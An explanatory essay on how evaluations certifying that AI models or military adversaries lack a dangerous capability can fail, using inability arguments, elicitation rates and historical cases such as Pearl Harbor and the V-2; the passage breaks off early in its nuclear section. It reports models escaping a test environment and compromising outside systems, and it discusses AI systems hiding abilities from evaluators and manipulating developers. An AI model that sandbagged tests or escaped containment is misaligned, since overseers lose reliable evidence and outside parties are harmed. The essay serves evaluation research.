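# How evaluations that certify the absence of a dangerous capability can fail

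## What it means to certify that a dangerous capability is absent

A finding of absence is a formal judgement that an actor or a system cannot carry out a specific threat. Military staffs and intelligence agencies have long issued such findings about foreign powers, judging, for instance, that an enemy's aircraft cannot torpedo ships in a shallow harbour or that a rival state is years away from its first atomic bomb. Since about 2023, the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models have issued them about their own products. They typically claim that a model cannot help an amateur make a biological weapon, or cannot break into a well-defended computer network by itself.

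People act on a finding of absence. An admiral leaves the harbour without torpedo nets, or a company releases a model without the safeguards it would otherwise have needed. The more serious error is therefore a false negative, a finding of absence when the capability is present, because it leads people to forgo defences they need. A false positive mostly causes expense and delay. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, notes that developers may send doubtful models on to further tests because missing a harmful capability is worse than testing again.

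To check a finding, readers need to know which threat it covers. A threat model specifies this by describing who could cause which harm, by what steps and with what means. Without one, no test could refute the claim that "the model is not dangerous".

### Ability, intention and means

A finding that a dangerous capability is absent concerns what an actor can do, not what the actor wants. *Safety Cases* (2024), an early attempt to explain how developers might justify releasing a powerful system, illustrates the difference with a robber and a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant, because the robber does not steal, or because the robber is in jail. Only the first reason is an argument from inability. The other two require evidence about the robber's character and the jail, respectively. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same distinction for AI: showing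 that a system can complete a task reveals little about when the system will attempt it. A finding of absence is attractive because, if it is true, nobody has to settle the harder question of intention.

What an actor can do also depends on the resources it already has. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (Musheno, 2026), written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes a threshold at which a harm becomes feasible. Every actor already has some of what is needed to reach it, such as money, materials, trained people and tools, and an AI model adds more. A model may explain uranium enrichment, but it doesn't supply centrifuges. The same model can therefore leave an amateur far below the threshold and still be useful to a state with a nuclear industry.

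So a finding about a model means little unless it specifies who is using the model. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), developers' policies often leave unclear whether they assess the model's raw ability or what a particular attacker could do with it, and tests without an expert attacker can understate the risk.

A lack of tools is an especially weak reason to certify that a capability is absent when the system can get those tools itself. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) notes in a footnote that a highly autonomous system could gain access or tools that nobody meant to give it. According to Musheno, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. A claim that these models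 had no internet access would have become false during the test.

### Direct and indirect arguments

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to argue that a system is unable to do something. A direct inability argument is that the system failed when evaluators made it try. An indirect inability argument is that the system lacks a part or skill that the task needs. The paper is about AI systems that manipulate employees of the company that built them. Direct evidence that a model can't do this would come from experiments in which it tries to manipulate human volunteers in realistic settings. Indirect evidence would come from tests in which it does badly at planning, working out what other people think, or understanding its own situation.

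A household case has the same structure. Two parents keep a bottle of pills on a high kitchen shelf and decide they don't need a lock because their four-year-old son can't get to it. They could argue this directly, by pointing out that he failed when they asked him to fetch the bottle on Sunday. They could also argue it indirectly, by pointing out that reaching the bottle takes a stepladder, which is in the locked garage.

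The indirect argument is that threat T needs part C and the actor lacks C, so the actor cannot do T. A decision that rests on this argument needs four premises, not just these two.

1. C is needed: T cannot happen unless something does the job that C does.
2. Nothing can replace C: no other part, route or helper within the actor's reach does that job.
3. C is missing: the actor does not have it.
4. C will stay missing for as long as the decision stands.

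Any one of these can be false while the other three are true. The shelf may be lower than the parents remember, so the boy can reach the bottle on tiptoe. He may need extra height but have a substitute for the stepladder, such as a chair or an older sister who lifts the bottle down for him. The stepladder may be behind the kitchen door, where his father left it last night, rather than in the garage. Or it may be in the garage today but come out on Thursday, when somebody needs to change a light bulb and the bottle is still on the shelf.

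If the parents are 90 per cent sure of each of the four premises, and the premises are independent, they can be only about 66 per cent sure that all four are true (0.9 to the fourth power). If a premise is false, the boy may still fail for some reason they never thought of, but he would then be safe only by luck.

AI developers use the indirect form, which they call bottleneck assessment. Experts identify a skill whose absence blocks the harm, such as laboratory technique for an amateur who wants a biological weapon, and evaluators test whether a model can make up for the missing skill. The Frontier Model Forum lists weaknesses of this method that closely match the premises. Experts may pick the wrong bottleneck, so that a model that fails at devising new biological threats still helps in ways nobody tested. An attacker may combine two models, one good at ideas and the other at practical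 detail, to get past obstacles that stop each model alone. And a model that fails with today's tools may pass with later ones. Dassanayake and colleagues add that strength in one skill can offset weakness in another. For example, a model that plans badly but reads people well might still manipulate someone in a short conversation. They consider the indirect form generally weaker because it assumes that the list of parts covers every route to the harm, and they recommend direct evidence wherever developers can get it.

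Evaluators often cannot test for a dangerous capability by having the subject attempt the dangerous task. An intelligence agency cannot make a foreign navy take a test, and a responsible laboratory will not have a model make a pathogen to see whether it can. AI evaluations therefore mostly use proxy tasks, which stand in for tasks that are too harmful or expensive to run. *Safety Cases* describes the full procedure. A red team, which plays the attacker, lists the strategies by which the system could cause unacceptable harm. It then designs proxy tasks that the system would have to be able to do to carry out those strategies. Evaluators train the system on the proxy tasks and confirm that it still fails. They also have to argue that this training would have brought out the ability, that the system will stay incapable while it is in use, and that the red team finds strategies about as well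 as real attackers would.

The second link, from failure on the proxy to failure at the real task, rests on the assumption that the real task requires what the proxy measures. A direct argument that uses proxies therefore includes part of the indirect argument.

### What a failed test shows

If the boy fetches the bottle, his parents know he can. If he doesn't, that is evidence that he can't only to the extent that the test would have revealed the ability if he had it. He may have been tired, there may have been no chair in the kitchen that morning, or he may have preferred not to let them know.

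A little probability makes the asymmetry exact. Let p be the probability, before the test, that the ability is present, and s the probability that the test brings it out if it is. Assume that nobody passes without the ability. After a failure, the probability that the ability is present all the same is

p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)]

If the probability p that a model has the capability is 0.5 before testing, failing a test that elicits the capability nine times in ten when it is present lowers that probability to about 9 per cent. Failing a test that elicits it only one time in five lowers the probability to 44 per cent, which is hardly evidence of absence. A reader who is told only that the model failed, without an estimate of the test's elicitation rate s, cannot tell which case applies.

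A model's measured capability can change greatly with its scaffold, the software around it that supplies tools, memory and repeated attempts. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) give the example of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited 5 per cent of a set of buffer overflows, flaws through which data spills past the memory reserved for it, on a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. When Project Naptime gave the same model a new scaffold, it exploited 71 per cent at the first try and all of them over several tries. Barnett and Thiergart conclude from cases like this that evaluations set a lower bound on capability and can never set an upper one. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues formally for a similar limit, that behaviour alone gives no upper bound unless the system under test cooperates, because a capable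 system can reproduce exactly the behaviour of one that lacks the ability.

A success proves only that the system can do the task it was tested on, which may be a poor stand-in for the threat, and a model that saw the answers during training can pass without the skill. Barnett and Thiergart are right that no test result amounts to proof, but a failure is still useful evidence if it lowers the probability that the ability is present from 50 per cent to 9. Evaluators can roughly estimate s, for example by running the same test on systems that they know to have the ability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* says that gaps in testing create uncertainty and do not prove that a dangerous capability exists.

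### When absence can be shown

Computer scientists had this argument about faults in programs at a conference in Rome in October 1969. The American computer scientist Alan Perlis suggested that a number of well-studied test cases would exhaust the testing problem. His Dutch colleague Edsger Dijkstra spoke next: "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs." The conference report, the NATO Science Committee's *Software Engineering Techniques* (1970), records the exchange, and a mailing-list thread, *CbyC and unit testing*, reproduces it.

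Dijkstra (1969) gave the reasoning in *Notes on Structured Programming*. His university had a computer with a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit integers. There are 2 to the 54th power possible multiplications, and although each took only tens of microseconds, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. A tester can therefore try only a sample, which may miss whole classes of critical cases. In *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition* (1970), he added that under random sampling "only the most obvious blunders will show up". His remedy was to stop treating the mechanism as a black box and use its internal structure to reason that if certain cases work, all the others must.

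Exhaustive search shows absence when the set of cases is small enough. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, a newsletter essay on Dijkstra's remark, points out that he allowed for this. Language models have far too many possible inputs for exhaustive search. They read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts of just ten tokens. Dijkstra's remedy is also hard to apply to language models, because training produces billions of numbers that no programmer wrote and that nobody can yet follow the way they can follow a well-built program.

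Sometimes a system's design is enough to show, without a test, that it lacks a capability. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* gives what it calls a trivial example: the architecture and training data of GPT-2, an early OpenAI text model, are enough to conclude that it cannot process audio. This holds only for GPT-2 on its own, since a transcription program could turn speech into text that it can read.

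A claim that a capability is absent is more secure when it rests on physical law. A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, and no clever design can replace it. But physics establishes only that the material is necessary. Intelligence agencies have to judge whether a given state has any, or will have any before the decision lapses.

### Capability thresholds and the argument from low scores

AI developers have published policies, usually called frontier AI safety frameworks, that tie their decisions to evaluation findings. These policies center on capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve of these policies. According to METR's 2025 count, as reported in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), nine of the twelve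 set capability thresholds, nine state conditions for halting deployment, and eight state conditions for halting development. Companies voluntarily committed at Seoul to having such frameworks, and laws such as the EU AI Act and California's SB-53 increasingly require them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the mechanism as a set of "if-then commitments", in which a specified response follows if the model reaches the threshold. A finding of absence is the judgement that the model has not reached it. *Safety Cases* explains the logic of an early Anthropic standard about models that can survive and copy themselves on the internet. A model is probably safe if it cannot replicate by itself, or if the company has secured its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and monitors its actions well enough. A developer who can show that the model cannot replicate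 by itself may therefore skip the security work.

To certify that a capability is absent, developers usually look for the sufficient evidence that takes the least work to gather. In the sequence the Frontier Model Forum describes, they first compare a new model with an older one they have already judged safe. If the new model is stronger, they test it for bottleneck skills. If no bottleneck remains, they simulate large parts of the threat, with and without the model's help.

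For some years, it was easy to establish that a model lacked a dangerous capability. Around the start of 2025, Lawrence Chan of METR told Transformer that companies implicitly relied on low benchmark scores to justify safety (*The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*). The reasoning was sound within limits. A biology quiz is much easier than making a biological weapon, so a model that fails the quiz, after a fair attempt to elicit its best performance, is very unlikely to be able to make the weapon. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketched a safety case on this basis. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Templates for particular threats followed, including one for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024).

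Passing the quiz is weaker evidence that a model is dangerous than failing it is that the model is safe. A pass only removes the reason for thinking the model safe. Models soon began to pass such tests. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer with a web search, came out in 2023, and models matched human performance within a year. LAB-Bench, a test of practical biology research skills, came out in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75 per cent on the LAB-Bench task of correcting errors in laboratory instructions, compared with about 79 per cent for human experts with internet access.

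*Safety Cases* had already rated arguments of this kind as weak for future systems, because a system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous skills. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, predicted to Transformer that inability arguments would fail over the next year, and he was roughly right. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show that the models had crossed a threshold.

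People still make claims of absence despite this, but the claims now depend more on things outside the model. In 2026, Musheno doubted that a malicious amateur would soon make a biological weapon with AI, because recent AI-assisted work on viruses had required expert researchers, DNA synthesis and long laboratory screening. That argument depends on the assumption that an attacker would need them too.

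## Is the missing part really needed? Pearl Harbor, the V-2 and the 1973 war

Assessors who rely on an indirect inability argument tend to put the least effort into checking whether the threat needs the missing part and whether anything could replace it. They can use spies, cameras and tests to find out whether an adversary has the part, but their belief that the threat needs it often comes from a rule of thumb or an old report, which they assume somebody else has tested.

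In 1941, 1943 and 1973, American, British and Israeli assessors were mostly right about what their adversaries lacked. Pearl Harbor was shallow, nobody had a practical solid-fuel rocket that could carry a ton of explosive from France to London, and Egypt did not have the bombers it wanted. The assessors were wrong to think an attacker needed deep water, solid fuel or bombers.

### Pearl Harbor and the 75-foot rule

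On the night of 11 November 1940, British carrier aircraft torpedoed Italian battleships at anchor in the harbour of Taranto. The American navy kept its Pacific battleships in Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, and its leaders saw the parallel. Eleven days after the raid, Admiral Harold Stark, the Chief of Naval Operations, wrote that his concern for the fleet's safety in Pearl Harbor had grown. *Pearl Harbor Attack*, the report of a congressional inquiry, quotes his letter. In January 1941 the Secretary of the Navy, Frank Knox, listed six dangers to the base and ranked attack by torpedo planes second, after bombing, in a letter now filed as the Navy Department's *Exhibit No. 40 (Hart Inquiry)* (1941).

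A torpedo dropped from an aircraft plunges well below its running depth before it levels out, and in shallow water it can bury itself in the bottom. On 15 February Stark wrote to Admiral Husband Kimmel, the new commander of the Pacific Fleet, that planners could assume a successful drop needed at least 75 feet of water, and that 150 feet was desirable (Navy Department, *Exhibit No. 17 (Hart Inquiry)*, 1941). Pearl Harbor was about 45 feet deep, and Stark concluded that the shallow water limited the need for anti-torpedo nets there.

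Stark gave no source for the 75 feet and did not say whose torpedoes it applied to. He mentioned Taranto, where he understood the British had dropped torpedoes in 14 to 15 fathoms (84 to 90 feet) of water. But a success in 84 feet of water is no evidence that 45 feet is too shallow.

The same letter contained a counter-example. At Dakar, in French West Africa, the French had surrounded the battleship Richelieu with double nets, although Stark described the water there as "very shallow". They had good reason to, because the British had attacked the ship in July 1940. A motorboat dropped depth charges under its stern, which failed to explode because the water was too shallow. Torpedo bombers from the carrier Hermes then damaged the stern, as the Naval Historical Society of Australia records. Time's *At Sea* described the raid to American readers and exaggerated the damage. Admiral James Richardson,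 Kimmel's predecessor, later quoted in his memoirs a charted depth of 7 fathoms, or 42 feet, where the British dropped their torpedoes. If that is right, British pilots had attacked in water well under the 75-foot minimum seven months before Stark wrote it down.

Nobody in the correspondence questioned the figure that spring. Kimmel (1941) replied on 12 March in a single paragraph, in *Exhibit No. 18 (Hart Inquiry)*, and recommended no nets until someone developed a light one that crews could lay quickly. On 20 March Admiral Claude Bloch, who commanded the naval district, gave the depth of 45 feet as one of his reasons for doing without nets.

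Those other reasons were serious. The existing nets were heavy and expensive, took a long time to lay, and needed anchors and moorings that filled about 200 yards of a crowded harbour. In January, Richardson had objected in the United States Fleet's *Situation Concerning the Security of the Fleet* (1941) that nets would hamper the fleet's only operating base in the area, and he thought an attack improbable. Even with a correct figure for the depth, the harbour might still have had no nets. But the 75-foot rule let commanders wait for a better net without feeling they were taking much risk.

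On 13 June Admiral Royal Ingersoll, writing from Stark's office, withdrew the rule in a letter to the naval districts, with a copy to Kimmel. He reported that American and British torpedoes had made excellent runs after initial dives of considerably less than 75 feet, so nobody could assume that any particular depth made an anchored ship safe. He added, in what is now the Navy Department's *Exhibit No. 19 (Hart Inquiry)* (1941), that an attacker would take depth into account and that an attack in 10 fathoms (60 feet) or more was "much more likely".

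That last remark could reassure an officer in Hawaii, but it gave him no estimate of his own risk. It compared deep harbours with shallow ones, assuming they were otherwise equal. They weren't, because an attacker who wanted to sink the Pacific Fleet had to go where the fleet was. Pearl Harbor still had no torpedo nets in December.

Japan's navy had at first faced the same obstacle. According to the Pearl Harbor Aviation Museum (2015), Japanese aircraft made mock attacks on warships in Saeki Bay in 1939, and their torpedoes plunged into the mud. An officer, Fumio Aiko, noted that Pearl Harbor, Manila, Singapore, Hong Kong and Vladivostok all averaged about 50 to 80 feet deep. Engineers at the Yokosuka naval arsenal then worked on the problem for two years.

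Pilots tried to make the torpedoes dive less deeply by flying differently. In the summer of 1941 they practised dropping them from 10 metres at only 100 knots, with wheels and flaps down so that the aircraft could stay in the air at that speed. The torpedoes still dived to about 20 metres, twice the depth available at Pearl Harbor.

Japanese engineers solved the problem by stopping the torpedo from rolling as it fell. A torpedo has horizontal rudders at the tail, and turning them up as it enters the water lifts its nose and makes the dive shallower. This works only if the torpedo is upright. If it has rolled 45 degrees, the rudders also push it off course, and if it is upside down, they drive it deeper. The engineers used a gyroscope to move two small fins in opposite directions, like the ailerons on an aircraft's wings, so that the torpedo stayed level. The metal fins were too small to work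 in air, so the engineers fitted them with wooden covers that had 30 times the area and broke off when the torpedo hit the water.

In test drops in September 1941, the torpedoes dived to about 12 metres. By early November selected pilots could usually keep the dive to 10 metres, and they could release from a height of 20 metres at 160 knots. In a last trial, two of three torpedoes ran properly and the other stuck in the bottom. The factory finished the order so late that the carrier Akagi stayed behind for the final batch and joined the fleet two days before the fleet left for Hawaii. On 7 December, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Battleship Row during the Pearl Harbor Attack*, aircraft launched 29 torpedoes at the ships on Battleship Row, and up to 21 hit. The Oklahoma and the West Virginia took as many as nine hits each and sank within minutes.

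Finding out in February how Japanese torpedoes behaved would have reassured Stark's staff, because the torpedoes plunged 150 feet in the open sea. It would have been more useful to work out what Japanese engineers would try if shallow water were the main protection for the American fleet. The British could have helped, since at Taranto they had kept the torpedo's nose from dropping too steeply by running a wire to it from a drum on the aircraft. The Japanese found an unrelated way to use torpedoes in shallow water.

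Kimmel told Congress after the war that the Navy Department had looked for such a device and failed to find it. That failure was weak evidence about what Japan could do, because the Japanese fired torpedoes freely in training and fixed what went wrong, while American squadrons had to drop their early Mark 13 torpedoes at no more than 110 knots from 50 feet. According to the Aviation Museum, Kimmel also misidentified the device. He credited the torpedo's large wooden tail fins, which the Japanese had used since about 1937 to stop it wobbling in flight.

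### The V-2 and the assumption of solid fuel

By April 1943 British intelligence had several reports that Germany was testing a long-range rocket, and some of them pointed to Peenemünde on the Baltic coast. Nobody in London knew what fuel it burned. According to *The Threat From Long-Range Weapons*, a chapter of the British official history, the first army paper described a rocket 95 feet long, weighing about nine and a half tons and fired from a projector some 100 yards long. These figures apparently assumed a solid propellant, but the paper did not state that assumption, so nothing prompted its readers to question it.

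The estimated weight then rose steeply. Duncan Sandys, the junior minister in charge of the investigation, suggested 70 tons in May, with a warhead of up to ten tons. In June, photographs of Peenemünde showed objects that seemed to be 38 feet long and seven feet across, and experts put their weight at 60 to 100 tons. Assuming solid fuel easily leads to such an estimate. A cylinder of those dimensions holds roughly 41 cubic metres. Cordite, the solid propellant that British experts mostly had in mind, is about 1.6 times as dense as water, so a cylinder packed with it would weigh about 65 tons.

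Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, doubted that a rocket of this size existed. At a Defence Committee meeting on 29 June, he argued that the Germans were unlikely to devote themselves to something so unwieldy, and that the uncamouflaged objects at Peenemünde looked like a hoax to cover another weapon, possibly a flying bomb. A flying bomb did exist. *Lost In Space*, Hunt's article in a Royal Air Force journal, gives a somewhat different account, in which Cherwell was convinced that no single-stage liquid-fuelled rocket could fly 150 to 200 miles. In both accounts, he underestimated what German engineers could build.

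The German A-4 rocket, later known as the V-2, burned alcohol with liquid oxygen. A solid charge burns inside its own container, so the whole container has to withstand the pressure. Liquids can sit in light tanks while a pump forces them into a small, strong combustion chamber, so a liquid-fuelled rocket can carry much less metal for each ton of fuel.

The rocket equation shows why a little extra metal matters so much:

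v = u ln(M/m)

Here v is the speed the rocket would gain without gravity or air resistance, u is the speed of its exhaust, M is its mass at launch, and m is its mass when the fuel has run out. The official history gives the A-4 a launch weight of nearly 13 tons, including about four tons of alcohol and five of oxygen. That leaves about four tons when the fuel has run out, so M/m is 3.25 and its natural logarithm is 1.18. In its successful test of October 1942, the rocket reached about 3,300 miles an hour, or 1,475 metres per second. Because gravity and air resistance slowed the rocket, its exhaust must have been faster than 1,475/1.18, or 1,250 metres per second.

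Of the four tons left at the end, about one was the warhead and three were tanks, engine, pumps and fins. So the A-4 had about a third of a ton of hardware for each ton of propellant. Write k for that fraction, P for the weight of the warhead and R for the ratio M/m that the range demands. The propellant needed is then

F = P(R − 1) / [1 − k(R − 1)]

and the launch weight is P + (1 + k)F. With P = 1, R = 3.25 and k = 1/3, this gives nine tons of propellant and 13 tons in all, as it should. The table changes one figure at a time for a rocket with the same warhead and range. The changes are illustrations and do not reproduce any wartime estimate of cordite's performance.

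| Hardware per ton of propellant | Exhaust speed compared with the A-4 | Launch weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 tons | the same | 13 tons |
| 0.40 tons | the same | 33 tons |
| 0.42 tons | the same | 59 tons |
| 0.45 tons | the same | no single-stage rocket works |
| 0.33 tons | 10 per cent slower | 38 tons |
| 0.33 tons | 15 per cent slower | no single-stage rocket works |

The jump comes from the formula's denominator. Extra hardware needs extra fuel to lift it, the extra fuel needs more hardware to hold it, and near a certain point the total approaches infinity. A modest error about the fuel can therefore make a rocket that fits on a road trailer seem absurdly large. Even a rocket engineer with only heavy solid motors can avoid this problem by building the rocket in stages and dropping the empty hardware on the way up.

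British experts could have read about liquid fuel in a library. The American physicist Robert Goddard had proposed hydrogen and oxygen in a 1919 paper, flew a rocket on petrol and liquid oxygen in 1926, and published *Liquid Propellant Rocket Development* in 1936. Hermann Oberth's 1923 German treatise also favoured liquids. The British also questioned a prisoner who believed that the propellant was pure alcohol, but other prisoners told wilder stories, and the experts had no particular reason to prefer his account.

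The assumption lost support after Isaac Lubbock, a fuel expert at the Asiatic Petroleum Company, visited the United States in the late summer of 1943 and saw work on liquid fuels and on pumps that replaced heavy bottles of compressed air. Within days of returning, he sketched a liquid-fuelled rocket about the size of the one in the photographs. Ten of a committee's eleven members then agreed that a single-stage rocket of that size could carry one to five tons for 200 miles. The eleventh, Alwyn Crow, who directed Britain's own rocket development, disputed the figures but accepted that a multi-stage rocket using the older technique could reach 130 miles.

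R. V. Jones, the Air Ministry's scientific intelligence officer, did better than Cherwell because he began with the evidence from Germany. His branch, Air Scientific Intelligence (1943), reported on 26 June that the rocket was real beyond doubt, but still put its weight at 40 to 80 tons. Jones told the Defence Committee that the case for the rocket was stronger than his correct 1940 case for German radio beams, but he declined to predict when the rocket would be ready. In 1944 he reduced his estimate of the warhead's weight to one ton.

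Sandys cared more about whether the rocket existed than about how it worked. This was sensible, because the decision to bomb its test station didn't depend on details such as the rocket's weight. The committee backed him, and 597 bombers set out for Peenemünde on the night of 17 August. A few days later Sandys (1943), in *Extracts from the report by Duncan Sandys on German long-range rocket development*, wrote that a range of 200 miles was "by no means impossible" if Germany had a new fuel of very high energy. He had identified the fuel as the crucial unknown, though he expected something more exotic than the alcohol the rocket actually burned.

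The false weight misdirected the search for launch sites. A 60-ton rocket would need heavy launching gear, so Sandys expected firing sites with railway lines and turntables, and the search for giant mortars wasted months. The real rocket could travel by road and take off from a small concrete platform. By early September 1944 Allied armies had overrun northern France, and the Chiefs of Staff believed the Allies held every site from which a rocket could reach London. Sandys announced on 7 September that the Battle of London was over. Hunt recounts that a rocket from a mobile launcher in The Hague killed three people in Chiswick the next day. Five weeks earlier the Joint Intelligence Committee had warned that it knew of no physical reason why the attack could not begin.

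### The 1973 war and "the conception"

On Yom Kippur, 6 October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel by surprise. The Agranat Commission (1974), the official Israeli inquiry, blamed the surprise largely on military intelligence and its "obdurate adherence" to a set of assumptions known as "the conception". The first assumption was that Egypt would not go to war until it had "sufficient air power to attack Israel in depth", and especially to strike the main airfields and paralyse Israel's air force. The second was that Syria would launch an all-out attack only together with Egypt. An error about Egypt therefore made the assessments of both fronts wrong.

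The conception was a claim about what Egypt would choose to do, given what it lacked. Egyptian troops were physically able to cross the Suez Canal without bombers. But according to the conception, Egypt's leaders would not order them to, because Israeli aircraft would then destroy the army and bomb Egyptian cities. A government can change that kind of judgement quickly, without acquiring new weapons.

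The conception had been good intelligence about Egyptian thinking in the early 1970s, and was far better founded than the 75-foot rule. Oren (2023), in *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War*, reports that it came from Egyptian documents and discussions that Ashraf Marwan, the son-in-law of the late president Gamal Abdel Nasser, passed to Israel. President Anwar Sadat wanted strike aircraft that could threaten Israel's cities. He had some on loan from Libya, with conditions attached, and Israel did not expect him to get enough Soviet aircraft before 1974 or 1975.

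The conception became obsolete in October 1972, when Sadat stopped waiting and told his generals to prepare for war with the weapons they had. The commission concluded that it had "in practice become obsolete" by the time of the war.

Bombers would have done two jobs for Egypt, and other weapons could do both. The first was to keep Israeli aircraft away from the Egyptian army. Soviet surface-to-air missiles near the canal could do this over a narrow strip of ground, without Egypt having to destroy Israeli airfields. The second was to deter Israel from bombing Cairo. Soviet Scud missiles offered a way to do this because they could reach Israeli cities. Egyptian infantry with portable anti-tank missiles could hold off counterattacking Israeli tanks.

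Sadat also made the task smaller, since he did not need to conquer Sinai. According to Oren, he wanted early gains that would break Israel's reputation for invincibility and lead to peace talks, perhaps with outside powers stopping the fighting. With that aim, his army could cross the canal, dig in and stay under the cover of its missiles. Israel's first counter-offensive in Sinai failed, and within a week the Israeli air force had lost so many aircraft and pilots that its commander pleaded for a ceasefire.

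Israel had evidence about these substitutes. Egypt's surface-to-air missiles had foiled Israeli sorties in August 1970, at the end of the previous round of fighting. The Scuds arrived in early summer 1973, and Israeli analysts argued over whether Egypt had them and who controlled them. They concluded that the missiles were probably not yet available to Egypt's forces. The Wilson Quarterly's *Why did Israel fail to anticipate the Yom Kippur War?* (2014), which summarises work by the political scientist Uri Bar-Joseph, treats Scuds as part of the conception, alongside long-range aircraft. Whether the Scuds were a substitute or part of the conception, their possible arrival was a reason to reopen the assessment. Asking what Egypt could achieve within range of its own surface-to-air missiles would have exposed the weakness of a premise about reaching Israel's airfields.

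Instead, the conception shaped how analysts read the warnings. They explained the unprecedented build-up along the canal as an exercise, like earlier ones, and the build-up in Syria as defensive. The day before the war, they still assessed war as "low probability".

Oren thinks the commission greatly exaggerated the importance of all this. He argues that working assumptions are normal, and that about 36 hours before the attack Israel's leaders had already set the intelligence assessment aside and begun to act on the suspicion that war might come. They still chose not to call up the reserves, because they trusted the standing army to hold. Israel had one division in Sinai against an invading force of five. Oren sees the real error as this confidence in the army, together with the political belief that Israel could keep the occupied territories without negotiating seriously. He adds that the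 inquiry's terms suited Prime Minister Golda Meir, since they left out diplomacy and focused on officers.

His objection is strong on the question of blame, and the commission's findings partly support it. The commission found that the army had no properly detailed plan for its regular forces to stop a joint attack alone, because it relied on a promise of early warning that intelligence had no grounds to give. Bar-Joseph offers a further explanation for why senior leaders stayed calm. Israel had secret listening devices near Cairo, and the leaders believed that these were on and had picked up nothing alarming. In fact, the head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, had kept them off until the morning of the attack, so their silence was not evidence of anything. Still, none of this justifies the conception. Oren himself writes that it needed constant updating and that the analysts failed to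 check the stolen text against what Egypt was doing.

Hindsight makes their task look easier than it was. Anyone who knows how Egypt crossed the canal can pick out the reports of missiles in the files, but in 1973 they were one item among many, and previous exercises had ended without an attack. Commissions of inquiry study the assumptions that failed, so nobody counts how often similar ones held. A correct warning could also have looked like a false alarm. Oren points out that if Israel had mobilised in time, Sadat could have called off the attack and mocked the Israelis for panicking.

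A fairer test of the assessors is whether they had evidence beforehand that an attacker might manage without the missing part. Israel had the air battles of 1970, the American navy had Dakar, and British experts had Goddard's papers. This evidence was enough to justify asking how an attacker might do it, though it did not show when an attack would come.

### How to list the substitutes

It helps to write down what a part does before asking who has it. The parents who rely on locking up the stepladder should write "bring the boy's hand and the bottle to the same height". That wording covers the chair, and also anything that brings the bottle down, such as a broom handle or a grandmother who forgets to put it back.

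Assessors can then list every way they can find to do the job. Another device may replace the missing part, as the fins on Japan's torpedoes removed the need for deep water. A helper may supply what is missing, such as a human expert or a second model with a skill that an AI model lacks. An adversary may divide the job into stages, or reduce it until existing tools are enough. Assessors can easily miss this last possibility because they usually picture the attack they fear most, which may be much larger than the one the adversary needs. They can look for options in published research and other countries' experience. The list should also include failed attempts, since Japanese engineers learned what to fix from the torpedoes that stuck in the mud at Saeki Bay.

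The people who wrote the original finding will tend to list few ways around the missing part. A separate group should take the adversary's side and be told that the part is unavailable and that they have to succeed anyway. They should estimate how long each route would take. Japan needed about two years to adapt its torpedoes to shallow water, so a finding that was true of them in early 1941 could be false by the end of the year. A planner with that estimate would have known to check again before then.

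Assessors also need to test the routes against the adversary's skill, money and standard of success, which may differ from their own. Richardson conceded in his memoirs that he had wrongly assumed that an attack American torpedoes could not carry out was also impossible with Japanese ones. An assessor's failure to find a substitute is weak evidence that none exists, unless the search was likely to find one. The adversary may also accept a result that the assessor would reject. By Hunt's account, half the V-2s fell within a box of 16 by 13 miles, which made them useless against a factory but adequate against London.

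If every imaginable substitute counted, no finding of absence would survive. Physics rules out some of them. A German prisoner who had been reliable on other subjects described a 120-ton rocket with a warhead of 60 to 80 tons and a range of up to 1,800 kilometres. Because the warhead made up at least half the launch weight, the ratio of launch weight to final weight could be at most 2, compared with 3.25 for the A-4. To fly more than five times as far as the A-4, the rocket would have needed an exhaust several times as fast. Analysts have to judge other substitutes by their cost, their likelihood and any signs that somebody is working on them. Physics rules out every substitute for fissile material, but American analysts misjudged the Soviet and Chinese supplies of it.

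## Is the part really missing? The Soviet, Chinese and Iraqi nuclear programmes

Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, whose atoms can split in a chain reaction fast enough to cause an explosion. To make it, a state can run a reactor, which turns some of the uranium in the fuel into plutonium, and then extract the plutonium chemically. Or it can enrich uranium, raising the share of the isotope uranium-235 from 0.7 per cent to about 90 per cent. Both routes start with uranium ore.

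American analysts who assessed the Soviet Union in the 1940s and China in the 1960s knew that a bomb needs fissile material, but they wrongly believed that the material, or something needed to make it, was missing. In Iraq, international inspectors spent the 1980s confirming that declared nuclear fuel was in place while Iraqi engineers worked on a second, undeclared supply of fissile material.

### Soviet uranium and the calcium from Bitterfeld

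In October 1946 the Office of Reports and Estimates, which soon became part of the new CIA, predicted a Soviet atomic bomb between 1950 and 1953. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) shows that later estimates became more precise and less accurate. The CIA's director told President Truman in *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) that mid-1950 was the earliest date "remotely possible" and mid-1953 the most probable.

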